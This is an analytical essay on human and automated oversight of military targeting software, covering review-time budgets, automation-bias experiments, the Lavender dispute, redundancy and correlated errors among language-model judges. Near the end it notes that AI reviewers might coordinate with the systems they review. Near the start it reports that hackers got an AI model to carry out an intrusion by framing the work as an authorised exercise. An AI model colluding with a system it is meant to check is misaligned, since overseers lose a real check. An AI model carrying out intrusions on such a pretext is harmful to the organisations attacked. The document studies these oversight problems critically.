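Oktenli would enforce the ban on self-execution through a separate permission check outside the model, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI does not control. A safeguard inside the model can fail when the model is deceived. In an attack disclosed in November 2025, hackers got a commercial AI model to carry out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations by presenting the work as an authorised defensive exercise.

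The rules would give a reviewer much of the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require. They would do less to stop a tired reviewer from approving everything. Sending a case to a senior officer takes time and may put it before someone who knows less about it. Wei and Shu present their argument as conceptual and have not tested the design. They also keep its internal methods secret, so other researchers could not test those methods from the paper. A strict ban on self-execution would also rule out any automatic defence that relies on a model's output, even against an incoming missile.

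### A time budget

An invented example shows how much a human decision can cost when missiles are on their way. A base's radar picks up five tracks at a distance of 300 km, all approaching at 1 km/s, so they will arrive in 300 seconds. The crew needs 60 seconds to establish the tracks, and an interceptor needs 90 seconds to reach its target. That leaves 150 seconds for review. A reviewer who needs 40 seconds per track can decide three of the five. In general,

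tracks reviewed = (distance / speed − tracking time − interception time) / review time,

rounded down to a whole number.

Suppose that four of the tracks are missiles and the fifth is a friendly aircraft that the radar and software have misclassified as a missile. The reviewer checks the tracks in random order and never makes an error, and every interceptor hits. For the bounded mission, the commander has already authorised the interception of up to six fast tracks in this sector.

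| Form of authorisation | Tracks reviewed in time | Missiles that get through, on average | Chance of shooting down the friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | 3 | 1.6 | 0% |
| Bounded mission | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Veto, with launch at the last moment | 3 | 0 | 40% |
| Abort command, with launch at once | 2 | 0 | 60% |
| Veto, then abort command | 5 | 0 | 0% |

Requiring approval for each target fully protects the aircraft, but the battery doesn't fire at the two tracks the reviewer never reaches, and on average 1.6 of those are missiles. With a veto, the battery fires at those two tracks as well, which keeps the base safe, but there is a two-in-five chance that one of them is the aircraft. If the battery fires at once and relies on an abort command, the reviewer has only the 90 seconds while the interceptors are in flight, which is enough time to check two tracks.

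The combination in the last row works because the reviewer keeps reviewing after launch. The battery waits until the last moment to fire, and the reviewer has 150 seconds before launch and 90 during flight. Five reviews take 200 of those 240 seconds. The drawbacks are that there is no time for a second shot if the interceptor misses, and that the aircraft's safety depends on a working link to the interceptor.

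Before the attack, a commander could also arrange for enough review time. Two reviewers could check all five tracks, and one could do so if the radar detected them at 350 km. Alternatively, software could select which tracks need human review. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The software decides if the set has one label, and a person decides if it has several. If the friendly aircraft were the only track with two labels, a single review would be enough. But if the software confidently labelled the aircraft a missile, nobody would review it.

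### Minimum review times

Forty seconds per track was an assumption, and a commander under pressure might allow much less. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it and they notified Congress. The rule would not apply to defensive systems that must respond faster.

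The group reasons that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and keep gaining understanding until about seven seconds, after which more time helps less. One study it cites measured how long drivers in a laboratory needed to understand the traffic around an automated car, and another dealt with identifying friendly forces in combat. Noticing a lorry in the next lane is a poor model for deciding whether the people in it are combatants, because that decision may require checking a second source or calling someone. For most targeting, the evidence supports five seconds only as the minimum a person needs to see what is on the screen.

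The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the group's own account of the Patriot. The group says that the operator who shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, and that with so little time there was no meaningful difference between automatic and manual fire. A five-second minimum could leave even less time, and the Patriot might be exempt anyway under the exception for urgent defence. The group accepts that the minimum would not guarantee good judgement, but argues that it would at least make human approval the norm, so that anyone who wanted to remove the person would have to justify it.

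That is probably the best argument for the rule. A minimum time would also prevent the fastest approvals, including those made in the 3.6 seconds per target that one officer would have at the highest rate claimed for Maven. But the time would have to be counted per target for each reviewer, because a reviewer with five tracks in a single five-second window would have only one second for each.

### Approving in advance

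If people have so little time at the moment of attack, they might exercise better control by deciding earlier, as Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in another 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute. He thinks militaries should use doctrine and rules of engagement to set how many false alarms to accept in exchange for fewer misses, rather than leave a frightened individual to decide each time.

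Santoro imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and that soldiers then see one. The usual argument for leaving the decision to them is that they can read the context, such as how the van moves and whether it behaves unlike other traffic. Santoro replies that if such cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, designers can in principle put them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. He also rejects the objection that combat is too varied for any model, because a situation that defeats a well-trained model would probably also defeat a person with a few seconds to think. He would have operators watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as a drift in its pattern of attacks, and leave individual decisions alone.

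Responsibility could survive this change. An engineer who ignored a known fault, or a procurement officer who skipped the proper checks, could answer for the result as a negligent soldier does. The tracing condition allows responsibility to rest on such earlier choices. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, similarly argues that control does not rule out fully autonomous use, and that people can use such systems as extensions of their own will. The US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not specify when someone must exercise that judgment.

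Asaro and O'Connell argue that a human must make a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast this view with that of the legal scholar Roorda, who thinks NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks and choosing weapons can preserve control. Annett and Giordano warn that as autonomy increases, judgement shifts to design and policy, and nobody deliberates at the point of action.

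Approval given in advance can become outdated because circumstances change. Suppose an officer permits a loitering munition to attack military trucks in a small area for the next 30 minutes. A car travelling at 40 km/h can cover 20 km in that time, so a family that was nowhere near the area when the officer checked it could be beside the target when the munition strikes. If the permission lasted two minutes, a car at that speed could reach the area only from within about 1.3 km.

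An officer who approves a 30-minute search is approving a description of a target, and the munition may apply that description to something the officer has never seen. Soldiers have always accepted some delay between the decision to fire and the impact, and a gunner usually cannot call back an artillery shell or a homing missile. But the gunner has chosen a particular target and knows roughly when the shell will land.

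A better reply is to limit the permission to what the officer can foresee. A long permission may be reasonable for attacking warships on an empty stretch of sea, where the surroundings change slowly, or for intercepting objects that approach a base at 1 km/s, because no civilian vehicle approaches at that speed. A permission to attack trucks in a town would need to be much shorter. The permission could also lapse if the munition's sensors became unreliable or detected people nearby, and the system would then return the decision to a person, as Oktenli proposes. A supplier's update can also alter a model's errors, as Wei and Shu note, so permission for one version should not automatically carry over to the next.

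These limits help only with changes that someone anticipated or that the sensors can detect. For other changes, Santoro argues that a person deciding at the last moment would do no better. This may be true of an officer who has a few seconds and, as Santoro assumes, no more information than the system. The argument is less convincing when the officer can consult another source, such as the direct sensor lines that exposed the false alarm of June 1980. His point about unfamiliar situations is also weaker than he suggests, because if neither the model nor the soldier can tell what is in the white van, they can often hold fire and keep watching, which a crew facing an incoming missile cannot do.

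## How well do people catch the machine's errors?

An officer may accept the software's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Much of the early research on it concerned aircraft cockpits, where a pilot can check the computer against the instruments.

### Errors in a simulated cockpit

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published an experiment in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that prompted them. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the results as a warning about cockpit design. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, the students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. They had to press the right button whenever they passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red,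 which happened 100 times over eight trials. The computer announced most of these events and recommended a response. The researchers told the students who had the computer that it could be wrong but that the map and gauges never were.

On six occasions the computer failed to announce an event. Students who had the computer missed 2.44 of these events on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions it recommended something that the map or gauges contradicted, and the students followed the recommendation 3.92 times on average. Almost a quarter followed it all six times.

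The students thought the computer's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in the computer does not explain their errors. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds. Overall, students with the computer still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. Someone who saw only these averages would have recommended the computer without knowing about the new errors that came with it.

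### Knowing a little about AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a military task and a far larger sample. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

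Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. Among people with the lowest scores, 20% switched their answer after advice from the AI. The rate peaked at 25% among those with middling scores and fell to 16% among those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

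The rates cover both good and bad advice, so some of the people who switched were correcting a mistake. They also include rounds where the AI agreed with the person's first answer, leaving no reason to switch. The curve therefore shows who is most easily swayed, and those people may not make the most errors. If the curve holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make them more willing to defer to an AI.

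### Tests with cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, the cadets followed the AI's wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%.

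This is encouraging, but the figures include only people who switched to the AI's wrong answer, not those who had already made the same mistake. The cadets were volunteers earning a tiny amount of course credit, and the civilians had answered three years earlier. The difference may be due to West Point's training or to the kind of person who gets in. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if the description is true, but a supplier that overstated its testing could mislead careful officers more than careless ones.

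*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports the two experiments closest to current practice, which tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust, and no automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was largest when the expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. A reader of Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether the personnel would have reacted differently if nobody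 had been studying them.

Even if they reacted naturally, approving fewer strikes doesn't show that they caught errors. An officer who distrusts the software may reject good and bad recommendations alike. More detail may then restore the officer's confidence without helping them tell good recommendations from bad. Kahn and her co-authors cite research suggesting that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

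Other experiments point the opposite way. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, and participants reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed with them at random. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military settings, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, but people's accounts of their own checking are unreliable. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers asked pilots how they had reached their decisions in simulated flights, the pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared.

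The studies of cadets and Israeli personnel should carry more weight for today's systems than the 1999 experiment, because the participants had military training and the tasks resembled targeting. These studies give good reason to doubt that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. But the cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, so their answers are a poor guide to how an officer would behave after weeks of approving targets that nearly always seemed right.

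### What a weak reviewer leaves behind

In the coastal-defence example, the software flags 18.5 contacts a day, of which 9.5 are harmless. A reviewer who rejects 80% of the harmless contacts lets through 1.9 a day, or 57 in a 30-day month, while one who rejects 30% lets through about 6.7 a day, or 200 a month. In both cases the navy could truthfully say that a person had approved every attack. Skitka's students rejected about 35% of the computer's wrong instructions. At that rate, a reviewer in the coastal example would let through 6.2 harmless contacts a day.

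The share of false flags that a reviewer rejects isn't a sufficient measure either. Suppose a reviewer distrusts the software and rejects four out of five flags at random. This also leaves 1.9 false flags, but the reviewer has dismissed 7.2 of the nine hostile contacts the software found. About half of the remaining flags are still wrong, as before the review. If a more discerning reviewer rejects 80% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones, 81% of the remaining flags are right. To judge its reviewers, a navy would have to measure the shares of both false and true flags that they reject.

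One officer on an eight-hour shift would have about 26 minutes to review each flag, so a careless review would be due to habit, fatigue or pressure from superiors rather than a lack of time.

### Vincennes, the Patriots and Lavender

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and her colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation supports at least part of that account. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing steadily, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Closer attention to the Aegis system could have saved the people on the airliner.

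In two accidents in 2003 that killed three airmen, the Patriot missile system was wrong and its crews did not stop it. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to failures in tracking and in telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, combined with an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crew that shot down the British Tornado had almost no time to judge for themselves, so that accident is weak evidence about how people behave when they have time to check.

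There is a dispute over how reviewers checked the targets marked by Lavender, an Israeli system, during a long campaign in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians there as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The officers also put the system's error rate at about 10%.

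The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and her colleagues think the initial reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Relying on later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

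The evidence for the 20-second reviews is anonymous testimony that the army disputes, and it is unclear how common such reviews were. If the testimony is accurate, the content of the check matters more than its length. Confirming that a target was male could show that the software had picked out a woman by mistake, but it could never show that a man was not a militant, however long the reviewer spent on it. Catching that error would have required someone to look again at the intelligence. At ten minutes each, 37,000 such reviews would take about 770 eight-hour shifts, which an army could staff if it wanted to.

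If Kahn and her colleagues are right, the responsibility lies with the commander rather than the reviewer. A commander who accepts a low confidence level has decided in advance to tolerate more false alarms, and a reviewer who follows the rules will then approve many of them.

Shereshevsky raises a further problem that careful review would not solve. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often left such targets alone, partly because they could not find or attack them all. If software supplies lawful targets many times faster than analysts could, a reviewer who asks only whether each target is lawful will approve far more destruction. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument, and it is uncertain whether armies would show more restraint without the software. Commanders also create demand for targets. A former senior military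 official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks of any conflict, they have worked through their list and start asking for more.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can make things worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his argument, which is about public agencies rather than armies. Policies allow an agency to use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it. These policies depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, and Green finds no empirical evidence that they can. He argues that the policies therefore "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms" without making them safer. If an algorithm then causes harm, the agency can blame the employee who approved the result.

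Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, note that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that only advises. They think this software has escaped scrutiny because people wrongly presume that it leaves humans in charge. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper assured the public that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote him and recall an earlier demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Cooper's assurance may be true, but a team one-hundredth the size has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

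Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came in decision tasks. When the AI was better than the people, adding people lowered performance. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives a military example. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

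But the review sets a demanding standard, because a team can do worse than the better partner alone and still do better than the other one. People could also lower average accuracy and still catch a few of the worst errors, and catching those may matter more in targeting than average accuracy does.

Whether Green's objection succeeds depends largely on what would happen without the oversight rule. On the coast, if the navy would otherwise have let the software fire by itself, even the reviewer who catches only 30% of the false flags spares 2.8 harmless vessels a day. If the navy would instead have refused to use such inaccurate software, having a reviewer has made the other 6.7 wrongful attacks possible. Armed forces probably want the speed badly enough to use targeting software with or without a reviewer. But they would find it much harder to defend in public without a human decision to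 point to, so Green's worry applies at least in part.

Green's point about blame holds in either case. The officer on the coast did not choose the software, which is wrong in half its flags, or the threshold that produces them. Punishing the officer for approving a false flag would leave both unchanged. Green's solution is to make an agency show that the proposed oversight works before it adopts the algorithm. An armed force could do the same by running trials with its actual reviewers and publishing both rejection rates, or at least sharing them with an outside body that has the necessary clearance.

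### Remedies that researchers have tested

In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students. The computer again gave six wrong instructions, and students with the usual training followed 3.84 of them on average. Another group, who were taught about automation bias, the errors it causes and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. Ordering students to verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Adding a second crew member did not help either.

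Training was the only remedy that worked, and trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. No measure reduced the number of events that students missed because the computer failed to announce them. Similar training might lead a reviewer on the coast to reject more false flags, but there is no sign that it would help anyone notice the hostile contact that the software missed.

Another approach is to plant errors by slipping invented false flags into the queue. Kahn and her colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Planted flags might therefore keep reviewers alert, though the review did not test this. They would also make it possible to measure how good the reviewers are. Two planted flags a day would add about 11% to the work and total 14 after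 a week. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would reject about 11 of them, and one who catches 30% would reject about four.

Test data could be mistaken for real data, as happened at NORAD in November 1979. Reviewers who expect tests may also dismiss a real attack as one of them. The planted flags would need a hidden label that prevents any weapon from firing at them, and the commander should see that label before the alarm goes any further.

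Reviewers could also make their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. When people saw the model's answers, they became more accurate on the questions it had got right but not on the others, and they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same pattern. The tasks were not military, but in both aircraft studies participants committed to an answer before they received advice, which may be one reason wrong advice seldom swayed the cadets. Neither study tested giving the advice first.

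Hiding the software's assessment from a reviewer is difficult, because a reviewer who receives only flagged contacts already knows it. Staff would have to mix in unflagged contacts, and adding an equal number at random would raise the queue from 18.5 to 37 a day. The reviewer would still have 13 minutes for each, and about once in ten days the extra contacts would include the hostile one that the software had missed. A missile-defence crew with 150 seconds for five tracks would not have time to review extra ones.

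All these remedies assume that a reviewer is free to say no. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, commanders' attitudes and how the organisation evaluates its officers determine whether officers treat judgement as a duty or a delay. Threatening reviewers with consequences may not help. When Mosier and colleagues tried to make some of their pilots accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel that way.

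None of these experiments tested whether protecting reviewers from punishment would help them catch more errors. The case for protection is that approving a target is safer for an officer's career than rejecting it. An officer who rejects a real target may have to explain the attack that follows, while one who approves a false target may never learn of the mistake, because nobody checks. Planted flags would reduce this imbalance a little by giving officers who reject them a record of being right.

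## When does a second checker make the system safer?

If one reviewer lets errors through, an armed force could add another, or have a second program examine every contact. Engineers have relied on such redundancy for decades. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces its use in complex machines to a 1956 paper by John von Neumann, who was trying to build a working computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority result, so that the system could be more reliable than any one machine. How well this works depends on the voting rule and on how often the checkers make the same mistake.

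### Voting rules

On the coast, a program called a classifier sorts contacts into hostile and harmless. Each day it flags nine of the ten hostile contacts and 9.5 of the 190 harmless ones. Suppose the navy adds one or two equally accurate classifiers, and that all the classifiers' errors are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by another.

| Rule for flagging a contact | Hostile contacts flagged | Harmless contacts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
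|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| Both of two | 8.1 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Either of two | 9.9 | 18.5 | 35% |
| At least two of three | 9.7 | 1.4 | 88% |

Two independent classifiers both raise a false alarm on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of harmless contacts. Requiring them to agree removes nearly all the false flags, but raises the number of hostile contacts missed from 1 to 1.9 a day. If one classifier is enough to flag a contact, the navy misses only one hostile contact every ten days, but false flags almost double. Requiring two out of three classifiers to agree produces fewer misses and fewer false flags than using a single classifier.

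The navy could use different rules for different decisions. It could send a patrol boat to look at any contact that either classifier flags, about 28 a day, because a false alarm would only mean an unnecessary trip. It could then require both classifiers to agree before anyone fires.

### When the checkers share a mistake

Independence is a strong assumption. If *p* is the chance that each classifier raises a false alarm on a harmless contact, and *r* is the correlation of their errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always err together), then

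chance that both raise a false alarm = *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.5, the result is 2.6%, so about 5 false flags a day remain when both classifiers must agree, ten times the number in the table. When the first classifier wrongly flags a vessel, the second agrees 52.5% of the time instead of 5%. Even a correlation of 0.1 would leave 1.4 false flags a day, because independent errors coincide so rarely that a few shared errors outnumber those coincidences.

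Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent checkers fail at once because they share a weakness. This can happen even if the checkers have no contact with each other. Suppose one harmless vessel in ten appears against the sun's glare, and each classifier raises a false alarm on 41% of those vessels and 1% of the rest. Each classifier's average false-alarm rate is still 5%, and the two err independently on any particular vessel. Yet both will wrongly flag the same 3.2 or so vessels a day, because glare makes both more likely to err.

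In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too big for it to handle and shut down. Its identical backup failed the same way within milliseconds. Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* describes a similar problem in nuclear command, where several supposedly separate warning lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado and failed when a motor there overheated.

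Confidence in redundancy can also lead people to misread a real failure. Before 1982, the aviation industry taught pilots to treat any sign that all four engines of a Boeing 747 had stopped as an instrument fault, because it thought such a failure was so unlikely. In 1982, a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash and all four engines stopped. The crew restarted them only after the aircraft had glided below the cloud.

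Unlike ash, an enemy looks for weaknesses. Bunn (2004) observes in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that security has to withstand intelligent people who may think of an attack the designers did not. If one disguise deceives both classifiers, the enemy will put it on every boat. The classifiers' errors would then be more correlated in war than the navy had measured in peacetime.

### Programs written separately

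*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Once each program had passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted.

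Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results when a computer rounds numbers. Students at both universities made the common mistakes, and the programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of them.

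Supporters of the method disputed the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. The two researchers had concluded only that separate versions may still help, but by less than the theory predicts, and that other kinds of program might give different results.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents that write software (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They obtained 48 working versions in three programming languages, using agents and models from several companies. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Many agents made the same geometrical error, drawing the wrong circle around three points, and changing the language or agent did not remove the overlap.

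Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of all the failures by single versions came from one very poor version, which two better ones could always outvote. Just under a third of the groups still failed, on average about 416 times each, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. Voting removed mistakes that only one version made, but not those that two or more shared.

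### Language models as second opinions

An intelligence staff that uses a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, to summarise reports might ask another model to check the summaries. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often such models make the same mistake by comparing the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

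Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of voters. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of further models with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

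The problem appears to persist in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With that correlation and an 8% error rate for each, the formula for two classifiers gives a similar ratio of 7.4.

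Using models from different companies made almost no difference to how correlated their errors were. The average correlation was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Google models. Pairing a leading model with a weaker, openly available one reduced the correlation to 0.07. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three highly correlated models from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves, so it can be a mistake to accept much weaker checkers for the sake of independence.

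A panel can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote cannot identify which one. However, a buyer does not always know which model will be best, and a panel offers some protection against choosing a bad one.

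These studies used text, and none tested programs that recognise ships or vehicles in images. They still make the correlation of 0.5 in the coastal example look plausible, and they give a navy good reason to doubt any supplier that multiplies two error rates to estimate how often both programs will be wrong.

Kim and colleagues found that AI models overrate weaker models when marking their answers, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. The effect was larger when both models came from the same company, so a supplier's own model is a poor choice to review that supplier's software. AI reviewers might also coordinate with the systems they review, which would make their approval worthless as a check.

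An AI reviewer can examine every case without getting tired, so it could be useful for raising objections that a person must then resolve. The argument for letting its approval replace a person's is much weaker, because it would be especially likely to miss the errors the first system has already made.

### A simple monitor and a safe fallback

Engineers can have a second program check something simpler instead of repeating a difficult judgement. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex main controller runs the machine. This controller might be a neural network, which engineers cannot fully verify, or a human pilot. If a monitor detects that the machine is about to breach a safety limit, a switch transfers control to a backup that can keep the machine safe.

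The backup can be much less capable than the main controller. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a sophisticated controller alongside a simpler one based on the older 747. The simpler controller keeps the aircraft within limits that suited the 747.

The monitor must act while the backup can still succeed. *Certified Control* distinguishes the safe region, which contains all the acceptable states, from the smaller recovery region, from which the backup can always keep the machine safe. Suppose an uncrewed boat must not leave its patrol area. It travels at 15 m/s, needs 150 metres to stop, and has a monitor that checks its position once a second. Because the boat can travel 15 metres between checks, the monitor must start the stop whenever a check shows the boat within 165 metres of the boundary, or within 185 metres if the satellite position could be wrong by 20 metres.

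Engineers usually verify the backup in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace this verification. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. Such a proof depends on an accurate description of how the aircraft move.

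A monitor could hold a weapon to its mission's limits on area, time and number of strikes, but no simple measurement settles whether a vessel is hostile. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which deals with cloud computing, similarly distinguishes monitors that guard formally defined limits from checks on meaning, which can only give probabilities. A monitor that tried to recognise warships would be another classifier, and it might make the same errors as the first.

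A safe fallback is harder to find in war than on a railway. In the 1980s Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red whenever the programs disagreed. A stopped train is usually safe. Holding fire protects a fishing boat, but a ship that holds fire while a missile approaches may sink with its crew. A drone that returns to base may lead the enemy there, and one that lands may be captured with its weapons. Returning control to a person helps only if that person is available and can understand the situation in time.

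Holding fire is still the best fallback for an attack that can wait. For a gun defending a base, a simpler firing rule may be better. If its classifier became unreliable, the gun could fire only at objects approaching at 1 km/s or faster. It would miss slow drones, and the commander would have to accept that risk beforehand. An enemy could also try to trigger the fallback.

### Accidents in organisations

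Extra checkers add parts and people that can fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that people should expect accidents in systems that are both complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. He thought the Space Shuttle's many backups had made its workings mysterious even to its designers.

Downer shows how a backup can increase the danger, using the example of an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster from an explosion or the loss of all engines is about 2.8%. With four engines it is 3.9%, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. Similarly, a second classifier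 that can fire a weapon by itself adds a new way to start an attack, while one that can only veto does not.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, are more optimistic about redundancy. Gene Rochlin and his colleagues identified it as a key strategy in such organisations and criticised managers who remove it for efficiency. On US Navy ships, members of the navigation team know parts of one another's work and have enough spare time to watch for mistakes and help.

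This research shows that people can make redundancy work, but it also suggests that they need spare attention and a way to discover errors quickly, as navigators have when a position is wrong. Small teams using targeting software often have neither, so Perrow's warning seems more applicable to them. Slowing the process down would loosen the coupling and might do more good than adding another checker who had only seconds to intervene.

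Scott Sagan's history of American nuclear command falls between the two views. In the conclusion reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he judges that the military performed worse than people knew but better than they should have expected. He attributes the problems to the limits of organisations in general rather than to incompetence.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, there were calls for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could increase the danger. One of the new guards might be working with terrorists and could defeat the whole force. Guards might also make less effort because they expect their colleagues to act, and people who feel better protected may take greater risks.

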